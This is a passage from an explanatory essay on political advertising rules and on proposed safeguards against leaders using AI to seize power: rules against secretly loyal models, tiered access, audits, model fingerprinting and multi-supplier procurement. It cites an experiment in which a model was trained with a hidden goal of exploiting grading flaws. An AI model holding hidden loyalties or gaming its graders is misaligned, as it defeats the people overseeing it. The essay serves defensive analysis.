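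Rules about who is speaking and whose data they use can favour one side, even though they restrict speech less than rules about what speakers may say. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that platforms' bans on political advertisements helped Germany's far right. In the three months before the 2025 federal election, the AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political advertising spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. The AfD and similar parties rely more on unpaid posts and influencers, which the bans don't affect.

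The spending figures show who lost a campaigning tool, but not how many votes it brought them. Who Targets Me itself says that advertising didn't decide the state election that prompted its argument. It would keep the rules on transparency and checking advertisers' identities, and drop the targeting limits that it blames for the platforms' departure. That would probably make campaigns easier to monitor but also allow more profiling.

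Governments can also weaken rules by not enforcing them. *How Political Advertising Is Adapting Ahead of Hungary's 2026 Elections* (Resendiz-Eyler, 2026) reports that in January 2026, three months before the election, Hungary's justice ministry confirmed it had not chosen an authority to enforce the advertising regulation. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, notes that the governing party, Fidesz, and its allies had previously dominated digital political spending in Hungary. The group's monitoring found campaigns continuing through regional "news" pages and AI-made material that avoided openly asking for votes.

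The regulation limits this problem for the rules on targeting by making existing data protection authorities responsible for them, so a government can't leave those rules without an enforcer just by failing to appoint one. A government could still underfund the authority or fill it with allies.

### Sharing access to powerful systems

Warnings and advertising rules do little about a leader who has better AI than everyone else, or AI that obeys only that leader. To address these risks, Forethought proposes rules that AI developers would train their models to follow and that governments would write into their contracts. The rules would require models to obey the law, refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI and, when working for a government, refuse to serve a party's interests. Under the last rule, a ministry could use AI to explain a pension reform to the public, but not to find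 out which voters the reform could win over to the governing party.

The two may be hard to tell apart in practice. A request for a clearer explanation aimed at worried pensioners could be either. Forethought recognises that much misuse would look like ordinary lobbying in a single conversation, and suggests that companies keep records and look for patterns across many conversations. That would help catch abuse, but it would also give the companies a detailed view of what governments and parties are planning.

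It also recommends different levels of access for different abilities:

| Ability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Political and other strategy | The public where possible; otherwise company staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| Hacking | At first only people protecting critical systems, with several groups watching how they use it |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
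| Designing weapons | No wide sharing, but oversight by several government bodies |

Sharing strategic tools would prevent the governing party from having a much better adviser than its coalition partner or the opposition. A government would still have the advantage of more staff, more information and the power to act on the advice.

Forethought wants independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's inner workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Some evidence suggests this can work. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. But all four teams knew there was something to look for, and the hidden goal was to exploit flaws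 in how the model was graded rather than to serve a particular person.

A company head could also change a model after it passes its audit. Developers can guard against this by storing a digital fingerprint of the model in several places and checking later that the model still matches. A fingerprint only shows that the model hasn't changed, so it doesn't help if the auditors missed a hidden loyalty.

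Buying military AI from several suppliers protects against hidden loyalties. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With three suppliers, there is a 0.1% chance that all of them are compromised, but a 27% chance that at least one is. Using several suppliers is therefore safer only if one compromised system can't do much harm by itself. The suppliers also have to be independent, since three products built on the same model could all have the same hidden loyalty.

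National security makes these safeguards harder to apply, because a government may have good reasons not to tell the public what its best AI can do. Rivals and terrorists would learn it too. Forethought proposes informing a limited number of people who don't all answer to the same leader, including legislators from every major party, and publishing an edited version of the information. Legislators who learn of an abuse may still be unable to do much about it. For example, the US president can already restrict reports on the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders of Congress, who can't discuss them with colleagues or the public.

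Forethought admits that a leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that they are still worth having. A leader couldn't remove some of them alone, such as government oversight and contract terms that the technology itself enforces. Others would be harder to remove if they had few drawbacks and people had accepted the case for them. Some leaders might never consider seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity. The argument is plausible, but it depends on other people still having the power to object.

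### Testing AI used in diplomacy

A foreign ministry could start overseeing its diplomatic AI by recording a simulated leader's predictions before each negotiation and scoring them afterwards, since tests on past crises are unreliable. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

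Suppose a simulation of a president puts the chance of acceptance at 90% for each of ten offers, and the real president accepts seven. The squared error is 0.01 for each correct prediction and 0.81 for each wrong one, for an average of 0.25. Answering 50% every time would give the same average. The simulation sounds much better informed, but its overconfidence makes its predictions no more accurate by this measure.

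A ministry could publish its model's average prediction score without revealing which leaders it had simulated or what it had offered them. It could also inflate the score by asking easy questions, such as whether a president will attend a summit already on their schedule. Diplomats should answer the same questions without the model for comparison, and people outside the ministry, such as a legislative committee with security clearance, should help choose the questions.
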